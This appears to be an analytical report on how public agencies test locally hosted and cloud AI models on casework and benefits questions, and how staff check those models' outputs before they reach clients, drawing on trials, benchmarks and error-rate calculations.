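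The gateway solves a more general problem than the adviser tool did. OECD's *Albert API* (2026) reports that French administrations had been building AI projects in parallel and paying several times for similar work, while computing power was expensive. In *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, government inspectors Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues (2026) also found that ministries were developing separate general-purpose assistants, and called for shared infrastructure. By June 2025, the government was presenting Albert API to parliament as the shared technical base for translation, summaries, chat and programming help (Assemblée nationale, *Développement de l'intelligence artificielle dans la fonction publique*).

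Albert API runs at Outscale and is due to run on Nubo "soon", but DINUM doesn't specify whether Nubo will replace Outscale or be used alongside it. In Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 25* (2026), the record of a parliamentary hearing, DINUM's director Stéphanie Schaer explains that the finance ministry operates Nubo itself and the interior ministry operates a second state cloud, Pi. On Nubo, client data would stay on the state's own machines, but a local benefits office would still be sending its files to another part of government.

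### The Assistant IA trial

From December 2025 to June 2026, DINUM tested a chat assistant, the Assistant IA, with 10,000 licences. This was a separate product from the adviser tool. The Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), its agreement with DINUM, specifies the commercial model Mistral Medium, version 3 or later, on dedicated SecNumCloud infrastructure at Outscale. The model was neither small nor open-weight, and it ran on a contractor's hardware, so it was not locally hosted. The trial is still useful evidence about how officials take to a government-approved assistant. Officials checked the output themselves, and there was no separate review queue in the evaluation. A DINUM guide for staff (2026) places responsibility on the official who decides and signs.

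DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) is the official evaluation of the assistant. DITP, the government's public transformation directorate, carried it out with DINUM, the finance and justice ministries and a group of social scientists, using questionnaires, interviews with 19 testers and three focus groups with 33 participants in all. In the questionnaires, 75% of testers said the assistant was useful for their job and 65% would recommend it to a colleague. Two thirds thought it saved them time, but about half of those put the saving at less than an hour a week.

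Most testers who answered were not frontline caseworkers. About 86% were in the senior grade of the civil service, 35% managed other people and only 20% were beginners with this kind of AI. The finance ministry's responses fell from 1,359 in December to 465 in June. People who had lost interest in the tool were probably less likely to fill in the last form, which would push the satisfaction figures up.

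Usage was also lighter than those figures suggest. DINUM's *L'Assistant* reports that 10,000 users sent more than half a million messages and uploaded 150,000 documents in the first six months. That is about 50 messages per user, or two a week. Across all users, it averages roughly eight messages a minute during working hours.

The focus groups included a small experiment. Participants answered a chain of emails and summarised a six-page document, doing one task with the assistant and one without. Two independent markers graded the results out of 20.

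| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Mark without AI | Mark with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email reply | 21 minutes | 19 minutes | 14.14 | 15.09 |
| Summary | 33 minutes | 28 minutes | 14.15 | 15.43 |

These gains are plausible but weakly supported. Each task compares two different groups of about 15 volunteers, so a few fast writers could account for the difference. Both groups also did their unaided task first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. DITP warns that the results cannot be generalised to other officials. The marks reflect overall quality against a list of criteria. The evaluation does not report the number of factual errors with or without the assistant, which would matter more to a benefits office than saving five minutes.

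In the final questionnaire, 76% of testers named errors as a risk, and 60% named leaks of confidential data. Distrust of the answers was the most common obstacle to using the assistant. One manager said it saved no time because everything still needed validating. That complaint may well be a good sign, since the manager was checking the answers.

In the trial, 56% of staff said they now used outside tools such as ChatGPT less often at work, even though 57% thought other generative AI met their needs better. The opinion piece *L’État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents* (Carbon, 2026) points to the same weakness and argues that the state chose a tool that serves its staff badly. But a slightly worse approved assistant may be the better choice if the alternative is a caseworker pasting a family's file into a personal ChatGPT account.

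On 16 June 2026, the same month as the evaluation's final questionnaire, the government opened the assistant to about a million state employees, according to Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026). Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026) lists its functions as chat, transcription, document analysis and drafting. According to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, the government had not disclosed where the version for all staff would run. The Dutch provider SSC-ICT runs a model from the same Mistral Medium family on its own processors, so France could in principle host its assistant itself and keep the model.

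## How accurate are small models on casework?

Several research teams, unlike the French evaluators, have counted the errors that locally hosted models make on real child welfare records. The error rate varies a great deal with the question. A model with 4 billion parameters can pick out the records that mention opioids with very few mistakes. When Moon and colleagues asked a model twice that size whether a note showed a family making progress, it was wrong about a quarter of the time.

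### Has this family made progress?

The Canadian agency in that study worried that it stayed involved with some families for longer than necessary, which is intrusive for them and takes caseworkers away from other families. It wanted to know whether software could use the case notes to track a family's progress. The researchers had 52,748 notes on the 720 families, whose cases had lasted between 5 and 840 days.

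Each service plan sets broad objectives, with activities for particular people under them. About three quarters of the objectives used the same stock sentences, so the researchers tracked the activities, which are more specific. They divided the caseload into quarters by case length, drew 25 cases at random from each, and ran Llama 3.1 8B on every note in those 100 cases. They prompted the model to summarise the note and then answer yes or no to whether the summary showed progress on the activity. They compared its answers with one researcher's hand labels for the same notes, about 6,000 in all.

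A false positive is a note that the model marked as relevant to the activity but the researcher did not. A false negative is a relevant note that the model did not mark.

| Length of case | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | False positives (share of irrelevant notes) | False negatives (share of relevant notes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (5–145 days) | 80.4% | 0.604 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| Medium (146–232 days) | 78.2% | 0.550 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
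| Long (233–387 days) | 72.7% | 0.402 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| Longest (388–840 days) | 73.0% | 0.470 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The two error rates have different denominators, so counts are easier to follow. The rates imply that about 61 of every 100 notes from long cases were relevant. The model found 52 and missed 9. Of the 39 irrelevant notes, it left out 21 and wrongly marked 18 as relevant. A caseworker who opened all 70 marked notes would waste some time on the 18, but she would soon see that they had nothing to do with the plan. The 9 missed notes are the bigger problem because nothing would prompt her to open them.

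Agreement of 73% also flatters the model, since answering "yes" to every note would have scored 61%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

In the long cases, the model answered "yes" to 70% of the notes and the researcher to 61%. If they had given those answers at random, they would both have said "yes" to 0.70 × 0.61 of the notes and "no" to 0.30 × 0.39, for a chance agreement (*p*ₑ) of 0.544. Their raw agreement was 0.727, so kappa is (0.727 − 0.544) / (1 − 0.544), or 0.40. This means their agreement was 40% of the way from chance to perfect. The longest cases had almost the same raw agreement but a higher kappa, because only about 45% of their notes were relevant, which lowered chance agreement.

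On a common scale with arbitrary cut-offs, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". The model's agreement was moderate for short cases and slightly below moderate for long ones, which the agency most wanted help with.

### Why the model got notes wrong

Many of the false positives came from terms of art. "Safety plan" and "support system" have specific meanings in child welfare, but the model tended to accept any note about safety or support. Others occurred because the researchers had replaced names with placeholders to protect the families. When a plan required a particular parent to do something, the model accepted a note in which anyone did it. The human reader could usually tell who was who from pronouns and context.

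The false negatives often involved acronyms and the names of local services. The model missed a note reporting that a client was in hospital, that staff had "put her on a Form 1" and that she was now staying voluntarily. In Ontario, a Form 1 lets a doctor hold someone for a psychiatric assessment, so the note was clearly relevant to an activity about mental health treatment.

An agency could fix some of this by putting a glossary of local terms in the prompt. It could also give the model the same clues the caseworker has by leaving the names in, since the files would stay on its own server. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

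Other errors had less to do with the model than with the plan, which often went out of date in the longest cases. One parent who was meant to work on communicating with a relative was later put under house arrest and couldn't leave home to see their child. The later notes in these cases covered courts, custody and new health problems, and the model often marked them as progress on the old plan. A perfect model would have left them out, but would still have measured progress towards goals that no longer fitted the family. The agency's staff thought the software would be better used to detect when recent notes no longer match the plan and prompt the caseworker to revisit it, but nobody has tested this yet.

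Some notes had no agreed answer. In one case, the plan called for the agency to engage separated parents with a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them herself. The agency's own staff could see reasons both for and against counting this as progress on the activity, since mediation wasn't her job but caseworkers often do such things to build trust. In another case, a parent kept cancelling visits. The first few cancellations looked harmless, and they became evidence about the plan only after there had been several. A model that reads one note at a time can't detect this kind of pattern.

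Only one person labelled most of the notes, so the study cannot show how often two caseworkers would have agreed. This makes the kappa of 0.40 hard to interpret, because it would be poor if caseworkers normally reached 0.90 with each other but respectable if they reached 0.50.

### Narrower questions

Models score much higher when the question is whether a record mentions something specific. Perron, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Beyond ChatGPT*, gave four locally run models 2,956 hand-coded summaries of child welfare investigations and asked about substance-related problems. The models' F1 scores ranged from 89% to 95%, according to Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*. F1 combines precision, the share of marked records that are right, with recall, the share of relevant records that the model finds:

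F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

By the same measure, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 79% on the long Canadian cases. The 2024 test is now mainly of historical interest because its models are at least two generations old and two of the four (Mixtral 8×7B and Llama 3 70B) were far too big to count as small.

Qi and colleagues later ran a wider comparison using Alibaba's Qwen3 models on a single workstation in Michigan. They built four test sets from investigation summaries, each with 250 records that had the risk factor and 250 without it, and compared the models' answers with labels from earlier research. Some models also ran in reasoning mode, writing out intermediate steps before answering. The table gives kappa.

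| Risk factor | 1.7B, direct answer | 1.7B, reasoning | 4B, reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Substance-related problems | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Firearms | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Domestic violence | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Reasoning greatly improved the smallest models' results. With reasoning on, the 4-billion-parameter model took just over three seconds per record, and the 32-billion-parameter model took about twelve. Qi and colleagues conclude that bigger models are not better, but their figures support this only for the easier topics. On domestic violence, the largest model did clearly better than the 4-billion-parameter model, and it did best of all (0.85) without reasoning.

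The "correct" answers for opioids and firearms came from word lists that researchers had compiled before generative AI, so a high kappa on these topics, including the near-perfect opioid score, mostly means that the model can reproduce a good keyword search. An agency that only wants to find mentions of opioids could run the keyword search instead. The domestic violence labels are a harder test because trained social work students had read each record. Two students agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84, and the largest model agreed with their labels about as well.

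Half of the records in each test set were positive, which is rarely true of a real caseload. On domestic violence, the 4B model with reasoning correctly cleared 93% of the records without it and found an estimated 81% of the records with it, based on its kappa. If an agency ran the model on 1,000 records, 100 of which involved domestic violence, it would find 81 of those and wrongly mark 63 of the other 900. With the same error rates, about 44% of the marked records would be wrong, compared with 8% in the balanced test, because records without domestic violence would outnumber those with it nine to one.

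Perron and colleagues' 2026 study also found lower accuracy for rare drugs. They ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is twice the usual size limit for a small model, on their own hardware to sort investigation narratives by type of substance. An expert then checked about 100 records that the model had labeled for each type. All the alcohol and opioid labels were correct, as were 99% of those for cannabis and stimulants and 92% of those for sedatives, but only 56% of hallucinogen labels and 35% of inhalant labels were correct. One narrative mentioned tubes for "inhaling or snorting drugs", and the model labeled it as involving inhalants, although the drugs were cocaine and heroin. Another mentioned acid that someone had used to prepare crack cocaine, and the model treated it as LSD.

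The model also had to quote the words behind each label. About 93% of the quotations appeared word for word in the narrative, and the rest were close paraphrases. A reader can therefore catch a wrong label quickly, for example by seeing "inhaling or snorting drugs" beside the word "inhalant".

The study reports kappas of 0.94 to 1.00 for the five common types of substance, but these provide little evidence about missed cases. The expert compared marked records with records in which the model had found no specific substance. If a narrative mentioned both alcohol and heroin and the model found only the heroin, the test wouldn't have caught the error. The researchers also ran the model twice on the same records, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Of 7,707 narratives about substance problems, the model found stimulants in 1,647 both times and in 484 only once. Since 99% of stimulant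 labels were correct, most of those 484 were probably real cases that one run missed. This suggests that a single run misses at least a tenth of the narratives that mention stimulants.

### Why narrow questions are easier

The evidence for a narrow question, such as whether a record mentions stimulants, is usually in one place and uses distinctive words. "Tested positive for methamphetamine" answers that question regardless of who reads it or what happened later. To decide whether a note shows progress, a reader has to know what the plan asks for, which person the note refers to, what has happened since, and what the agency counts as progress. The reader can get any of these wrong, and the note may not contain any of them.

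Domestic violence falls in between, because caseworkers describe it in many ways and the reader must tell a current problem from an old one. Housing is similar. Qi, Perron and colleagues (2026) tested ten local models in *Benchmarking Local Large Language Models for Child Welfare Text Analysis* and found housing instability particularly challenging, since the signs range from plain statements of homelessness to passing mentions of frequent moves.

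The question asked is only part of the reason the Michigan and Canadian results differ. The Michigan test used newer models and finished investigation summaries, while the Canadian notes were day-to-day records of calls, visits and emails. But these factors don't explain the differences between topics within the Michigan test, because the same models read the same sort of document each time.

Small models can format an answer properly and still get it wrong. In Cersosimo's multiple-choice tests, a model with 1.7 billion parameters formatted its answers properly 99.9% of the time but was right 43% of the time. The best model, with 3 billion parameters, was right 76% of the time before any fine-tuning.

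### Open questions about benefits

Benefits caseworkers often need more than a yes or no. The answer to "My hours got cut—do I need to report that?", for example, depends on the state, the household and what the client has already reported. *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on questions like this about SNAP, the American food benefit. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, developed it with two non-profits, the Center for Civic Futures and Code for America.

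The benchmark has 459 scenarios, each with a list of points that a good answer should cover. SNAP policy experts validated the lists. A model's score is the weighted share of the listed points that its answers covered. The published breakdowns add up to 230 scored questions per model, so the scores seem to be based on about half of the scenarios. Vals AI reports a price for almost every model, which suggests that the models ran on commercial cloud services. No professional corrected the answers before scoring, so the results describe the models alone. Experiments with caseworkers are needed to show what happens when a person uses the answers.

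On 12 October 2026 the best score was 76.93%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Among open-weight models, MiniMax-M3 scored 64.14%, DeepSeek V4 62.92%, GLM 5.1 61.84% and Kimi K2.6 56.63%. An agency could in principle download MiniMax-M3, which scored about 13 points below the best commercial model. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro scored higher than these open-weight models, at 68.94%, and Xiaomi has released the weights of earlier MiMo models.

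Most of the open-weight models on the leaderboard are too large to run on a workstation. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters and GLM 5.1 about 750 billion. Even at 4 bits per parameter, they need roughly 500 GB and 375 GB of memory, and the graphics card in the Michigan workstation has 48 GB. The leaderboard does not list sizes, but the open-weight model most likely to fit is Laguna XS.2, a coding model that appears to have about 33 billion parameters and would need about 17 GB. It scored 41.41%, the lowest of the 50 models.

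Results from one coding model are weak evidence about small models in general. The leaderboard includes none of the models from the child welfare studies, so their accuracy on these questions is unknown. Still, an agency should not assume that a model that sorts case notes well can also explain benefit rules.

### What search, conversation and extra reasoning add

For twelve of the models, Vals AI ran the test under four conditions. The model either answered immediately or could first ask a simulated client follow-up questions, and each version was run with and without web search.

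| Condition | Average of all twelve | Claude Opus 4.8 | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek V4 | GLM 5.1 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28.2% | 36.6% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Web search only | 32.7% | 40.6% | 37.8% | 35.5% | 35.4% | 30.7% |
| Follow-up questions only | 52.7% | 60.9% | 51.6% | 53.3% | 53.0% | 50.4% |
| Both | 58.4% | 68.1% | 64.1% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 56.6% |

Follow-up questions added about 24 points on average, and web search added under 5. This makes sense because a household's entitlement depends on who lives there and what they earn. A caseworker who knows the case can put those facts in her first question, so she might get much of the benefit without a long exchange. Part of the gain may also come from the extra turns, which give a model more room to cover the points on the list.

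The small gain from web search probably understates how much retrieval could help an agency. Models did badly on matters that vary between local offices, such as how to reschedule a missed interview, and offices often don't publish those procedures. A locally hosted system could search the agency's internal manual, which Vals AI did not test but lists as future research. However, two of the twelve models scored slightly lower with web search than without it, and Kimi K2.6 ran about 58 searches per question and got a below-average result.

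A model that uses retrieval still has to reason, and scores fell when a question required combining several rules, such as those on household composition, deductions and a state's income limit. The average score was 55% on the 43 questions about income, which is central to most claims.

A small model can also spend longer on each question. Alkiek and colleagues measured the trade-off between time and accuracy on medical exam questions with a 4-billion-parameter model, using times for a data-centre graphics card.

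| Method | Correct answers | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 78.8% | 9.8 seconds |
| Answer three times and take the majority | 80.0% | 29.1 seconds |
| Reason before every answer | 86.2% | 81.0 seconds |
| Check each answer and reason only if in doubt (HARISSA) | 85.7% | 33.0 seconds |

In HARISSA, the model first answers without reasoning at length. A small statistical formula then estimates the probability that the answer is correct, using numbers the model computes internally at the end of the answer, which give some indication of whether it is right. If the probability is high enough, the user gets the answer. Otherwise the model starts again and reasons at length, which happened on 29% of the questions. The method keeps nearly all of the accuracy of always reasoning at length and cuts the wait by more than half, although 33 seconds is still a long time to wait with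 a client on the phone.

If the second answer also looks doubtful, the system can pass the question to a person. At the setting the researchers chose, it passed on 8.7% of the medical questions, which removed 32% of the wrong answers. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would answer 143 wrongly. The system would pass 87 questions to a person, including about 46 of the ones it got wrong, and the other 97 or so wrong answers would go straight to the user.

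Buying enough memory to run a larger model may be a better investment than having a smaller one reason for longer. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family got 88% of the medical questions right in 30 seconds without reasoning. But all of these were multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, which are rare in casework. HARISSA's formula also has to be trained on questions that someone has already marked, and earlier research found that such formulas transfer poorly from one kind of question to another, so an agency would have to train its own.

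### Testing a model on an agency's own files

An agency cannot tell from these scores how well a model will handle the agency's own notes, acronyms and forms. To find out, staff need to label a sample of real files and compare the model's answers with their own.

Staff should first define the question by writing down what counts as a "yes", including in awkward cases. Two of them should then label the same notes independently. Qi and colleagues accepted hand-labelled data only if the labellers reached a kappa of at least 0.80. If two experienced caseworkers can't get near that, a better model won't help, and staff should tighten the definition or leave the question to people.

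The sample should look like the real caseload. Only a random sample shows how many alarms will be false, though a balanced set is useful for comparing models. The sample should include enough long cases, because the Canadian model did poorly on them. It should also cover every client population, as Perron and colleagues advise human services managers, so that the agency can report error rates for each one.

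Testing a model's accuracy on rare problems takes a lot of staff time. If 5% of notes mention a problem, staff must read about 2,000 to find 100 examples, which takes each reader 67 hours at two minutes a note. A keyword search can find examples faster, but it misses the oddly worded notes that a model is also likely to miss. Staff must also read some of the notes that the model did not mark, because checking only the marked ones reveals false positives but not missed cases. Small samples leave a lot of doubt even when the results are perfect. In the substance study, all 100 alcohol labels in the sample were correct, but the true precision could still have been about 96%.

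The agency should use one part of the sample to choose the model and adjust the prompt, and keep the rest for a single final test. Otherwise the prompt may suit only the notes used to adjust it. The agency should run the final test on the same compressed file and machine that staff will use, and run it twice to see how often the answers change. For written answers, staff can use the method of Public Benefits Bench and, before reading the model's answer, list the points a good one must contain.

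Before they see the results, managers should decide what error rates they will accept, with separate limits for false positives and false negatives. The limit on false negatives can be looser for a count used in research than for a tool used to detect threats against a child.

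## How is an AI output checked before it affects a client?

An agency can measure how often its model is wrong by testing it on old files, but the test can't show whether the answer now on a caseworker's screen is wrong. Somebody still has to check that answer, and agencies have four main ways of doing so.

| Procedure | Who checks | Against what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second person | A supervisor | Approved sources and her own knowledge | Before the adviser sees the answer |
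| Checking one's own record | The professional who met the client | Her memory, and a transcript if there is one | Before the draft enters the file |
| Following statements to their sources | Whoever will use the text | The passage behind each statement | While reading |
| Sampling a batch | A small team | The original documents | After the model has finished, ideally before anyone uses the results |

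All four work the same way wherever the model runs. That helps, because most of the published examples come from cloud-hosted tools.

### A supervisor approves each answer

Citizens Advice is a network of about 250 local charities in England and Wales that help people with benefits, debt, housing and other problems. A trainee adviser who got stuck used to message a supervisor, who worked out the legal issue and replied. As demand rose, supervisors couldn't keep up, so branches in Greater Manchester built Caddy, an assistant that drafts the reply for the supervisor to check. They then developed it further with the British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI). Caddy's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, describes a system built on Amazon's commercial cloud rather than hosted locally. Anthropic's Claude generated the answers, according to *Building Caddy*, a Q&A published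 in March 2025 by SCVO, a Scottish charity body.

Suppose a man asks whether he can get help with his rent now that his partner has moved out. The adviser types the question into the chat program she already uses. Caddy, an AI tool, searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance and drafts an answer with links. As Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes, the draft goes to a supervisor, who can type edits in a box and then clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. If the supervisor approves the draft, the adviser receives it with any additions. If the supervisor rejects it, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments. The adviser then explains the answer to the client in her own words.

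This is a strong form of verification, since an experienced person sees every answer and the adviser cannot act on an unapproved draft. But the supervisor never speaks to the client and checks the draft against the question as the adviser typed it. If the adviser forgot to mention an adult son living in the flat, the draft may answer the typed question correctly but still be wrong for the client. The adviser also rewords the answer after the supervisor has checked it.

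i.AI tested Caddy in a randomised controlled trial. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* mentions a control group and more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used the tool, and Stanford Justice Innovation describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices, which appears to be the same exercise. Neither account gives the number of advisers or explains whether i.AI randomised advisers, offices or calls. The last point matters because people in control groups sometimes get hold of the tool anyway. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) admits that some have borrowed colleagues' laptops to use one, and suggests randomising whole teams to prevent it. Borrowing of this kind would make Caddy look less useful than it was.

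Supervisors passed 80% of Caddy's answers to advisers without revision. Answers took about four minutes, including the supervisor's check. According to Stanford Justice Innovation, the wait had previously been about ten minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice. The government's project page, *Caddy*, reports that they were also 1.5 times more likely to resolve clients' issues, but UKAuthority reports that they were 1.5 times more likely to *say* they could. That is a weaker finding, because an adviser who was confident but misinformed would say the same.

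The 80% is the share of Caddy's answers that supervisors passed unchanged, though Stanford Justice Innovation treats it as the share that were correct. If Caddy gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and the supervisors catch them all, they pass 80 answers, all of them right. If it gets 30 wrong, and the supervisors catch 18 and also reword two correct answers for tone, they again pass 80, but 12 of those are wrong. To tell these situations apart, an expert would have to research afresh the questions behind a random sample of approved answers, without seeing what Caddy or the supervisor had written.

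The other 20% of drafts did not necessarily contain errors. Some were poor because the adviser's question was vague, and others because Caddy could search only two websites, which didn't always cover specialised benefit or debt problems.

### The professional checks a draft of her own record

When software turns a conversation into case notes, the person who held the conversation usually checks them. MHCLG's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) describes a tool that the British housing ministry is developing with five English councils. A housing officer records an interview, the software transcribes it and drafts the notes, and the officer reviews and edits them. The ministry requires this review before anything the AI writes enters a case record.

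Unlike Caddy's supervisors, the officer was in the room, so she may remember that the tenant mentioned a court date even if the draft leaves it out. Her memory fades, though, so a check the same afternoon is more useful than one the following week. MHCLG notes that officers often write up their cases whenever they find time between appointments.

The best figures on this procedure come from *Using AI to personalise customers' “Confirmation of Advice” letters* (2026) by the Money Advice Trust, a British charity that runs the National Debtline. After a call, the charity sends the client a letter confirming the advice. Until now, this letter has been automated and fairly generic. The charity hired an outside AI company to build a tool that writes a personal letter from the call transcript and the client's record. It does not report where the model ran. In two pilots of 20 advisers each, the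 advisers read letters about their own calls and answered four questions about each one.

| Fault the adviser found | First pilot (191 letters) | Second pilot (370 letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice not correctly reported | 27.2% | 18.9% |
| Something missing | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Something that should not be there | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Inaccurate or confusing language | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| At least one of these | 65.4% | 53.8% |

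Between the pilots, the developers greatly reduced unwanted content, but the share of letters with something missing did not change. The advisers could report those omissions only because they had given the advice themselves. A colleague who saw only the letter would have had little chance of noticing them.

Advisers also rated how much work each letter needed. They judged 48.1% fit to send as they stood and 7.3% unusable, and thought they could fix the remaining 44.6% in under two or three minutes. *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* (Joseph, 2026) calls these results encouraging. They are encouraging as a measure of saved typing, but they don't measure harm. If the ratings come from the second pilot, as they appear to, advisers rated at least 11.6% of the letters quick to fix or fit to send even though those letters misreported the advice. A letter that tells a client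 to pay her credit card before her rent takes seconds to correct, but she could lose her home if the adviser misses the error.

The pilot advisers also had a form with questions about each kind of fault, which probably made them read more carefully than they would on a busy day. The time spent on such checks varies widely. Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* reports that some social workers spend a few minutes checking a transcription and others spend hours. Joseph writes that someone must always review the letters, but the charity has not yet decided how thorough the review will be once the tool is in regular use.

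### The reader follows each statement to its source

The caseworker in the opening case used this procedure. For each statement, she opened the linked note and asked whether it supported the statement or only covered the same topic. A reader who checked only that the note looked relevant would have missed the invented sentence about the father's course.

Good software makes the comparison quick. Minute, the i.AI tool that the housing ministry's version is based on, shows the transcript beside the draft and links each section to the matching part of the conversation, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Minute (GOV.UK)*. It runs in i.AI's cloud but, to protect privacy, keeps the recording and transcript only in the user's browser and deletes them when the user closes the tab. The officer must finish checking before then, and a manager who later doubts a sentence in the notes has no recording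 or transcript to check it against.

The reader also needs to know enough to judge the source. At England's Department for Education, a central team of experts writes policy guidance and answers regional officers' questions about it. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* describes a three-month experiment with an assistant that linked its answers to specific sections of the guidance. The assistant was built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's cloud service. The experts first judged its answers to old questions, then used an improved version on new ones for two weeks. dxw gives no error rates, but found that the links helped experts combine national guidance with their own knowledge of a local situation. The assistant could not combine the two itself, and its answers sometimes missed too much of the guidance's detail to be much help. dxw concludes that users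 must be able to recognise an inaccurate answer. A regional officer who doesn't know the rules may read the right paragraph and still not see that the answer has misapplied it.

Confirming each statement in a summary does not reveal what the summary omits, even if the reader makes no mistakes. For example, a reader could confirm all ten statements in a summary of a child's file without learning that the file also records a broken arm.

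Two checks can catch some omissions. A caseworker can run an ordinary keyword search for the few things no summary should omit, such as injuries, threats and court dates. A colleague can also read a sample of files in full, list the essential points of each before seeing its summary, and then count how many the summary includes. She needs to make the list first because a fluent summary influences what seems essential.

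### A team checks a random sample

When a model has labelled 50,000 old case notes, a team can check a random sample instead of rereading them all. The team defines what counts as an error, has a computer draw the sample, compares each sampled label with its note, and decides from the result whether to use the batch. The notes outside the sample remain unverified, so this procedure suits planning and research better than current casework.

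Suppose the team checks 300 notes and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 300 correct notes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is just under 1%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to 500 errors in the 50,000 notes. In general, a sample of *n* notes with no errors puts the rate below approximately 3/*n*, so the team would need an error-free sample of 3,000 to get the limit down to 50 errors. If the team finds one error among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, or 790 notes.

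The size of the sample matters far more than the size of the batch, so a sample of 300 notes is about as informative for a batch of 500,000 as for one of 50,000. But the calculation assumes the reviewers notice every error they read. If they notice only 60%, finding no errors in a sample of 300 is compatible with about 830 errors in a batch of 50,000.

A random sample also contains few people from small groups. Suppose 2% of the notes concern families who speak through an interpreter, and the model gets a fifth of those notes wrong and every other note right. All 200 errors would then fall in the same 1,000 notes. A random sample of 300 would include about six notes from these families, and about 30% of such samples would contain no errors at all. Even if all six notes were correct, the group's error rate could be as high as 39%. The team has to draw a separate sample from each group it cares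 about, perhaps another 300 notes, and report each rate separately. When it calculates an overall rate, it has to weight each group by its share of the caseload, or the small groups will count for too much. Rare labels also need their own samples, as with the hallucinogens and inhalants that a locally run model often got wrong.

The Government Digital Service scored 1,084 of the answers to the 23,838 questions users asked in the first public pilot of GOV.UK Chat, its cloud-hosted assistant. If a random sample of 1,084 answers showed 90% accuracy, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. The scoring took place after users had read the answers, so it measured errors but did not keep them from reaching users.

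People can sometimes review a whole batch of outputs if each item is short. i.AI's Consult tool sorts responses to public consultations into themes. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits, and that the median review took 23 seconds in a separate evaluation for the Scottish Government. At that pace, reviewing the disability benefits responses would have taken about 560 hours. It is unclear where Consult's model ran.

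Both evaluations show how hard it can be to decide what counts as an error. In the first, Consult agreed with the reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with one another. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that reviewers in the Scottish evaluation changed nothing for 60% of responses, and that their changes to the rest barely affected which themes ranked highest. That was good enough for ranking themes, where mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out, but they don't cancel out in one person's file. The 60% has the same weakness as Caddy's 80%, which is that it records what reviewers left unchanged.

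The oldest large sampling scheme in benefits work is much more thorough and doesn't involve AI. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how American states draw a random sample of SNAP households every month. Auditors re-examine each file, interview the household again and collect new information, so they can find a job that the client never disclosed. Comparing an AI output with the existing file could not reveal that job. This kind of review costs far too much to do for every household.

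Some agencies hope to automate the sampling. MHCLG plans continuous automated tests of its note-taking tool for accuracy and bias, so that it can "move away from periodic manual reviews". Automated tests can cover every note and may detect a sudden drop in quality within hours. But if a second language model scores the notes, it may miss plausible but false statements that the first one wrote. Only people who score some of the same notes can find out how often that happens.

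### How much error remains

Once a person has checked every output, the residual error depends on three quantities. The model is wrong with probability *e*. The checker finds and fixes a wrong output with probability *d*, and turns a correct output into a wrong one with probability *f*. Then

residual error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers errors that she misses, and the second covers errors that she introduces. Suppose *e* = 0.20, *d* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.02. Of 1,000 outputs, 200 are wrong before she checks them. She fixes 120 of these and misses 80. She also introduces errors into 16 of the 800 correct outputs. Clients therefore receive 96 wrong outputs, or 9.6%. These values are illustrative, and realistic figures for *d* have to come from experiments on how often professionals catch errors.

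| Change | *e* | *d* | *f* | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 9.6% |
| Better model | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 5.8% |
| Better checker | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 5.6% |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 3.8% |
| Much better model | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 2.8% |

Halving the model's errors does about as much good here as raising the checker's detection rate from 60% to 80%. A better model mainly requires equipment and improves every output, while better checking requires staff time on each output. A better model could also make checking less effective, because its remaining errors may be harder to see. If *e* fell to 0.10 but *d* fell to 0.30, the residual error would be 8.8%, and most of the gain would be lost.

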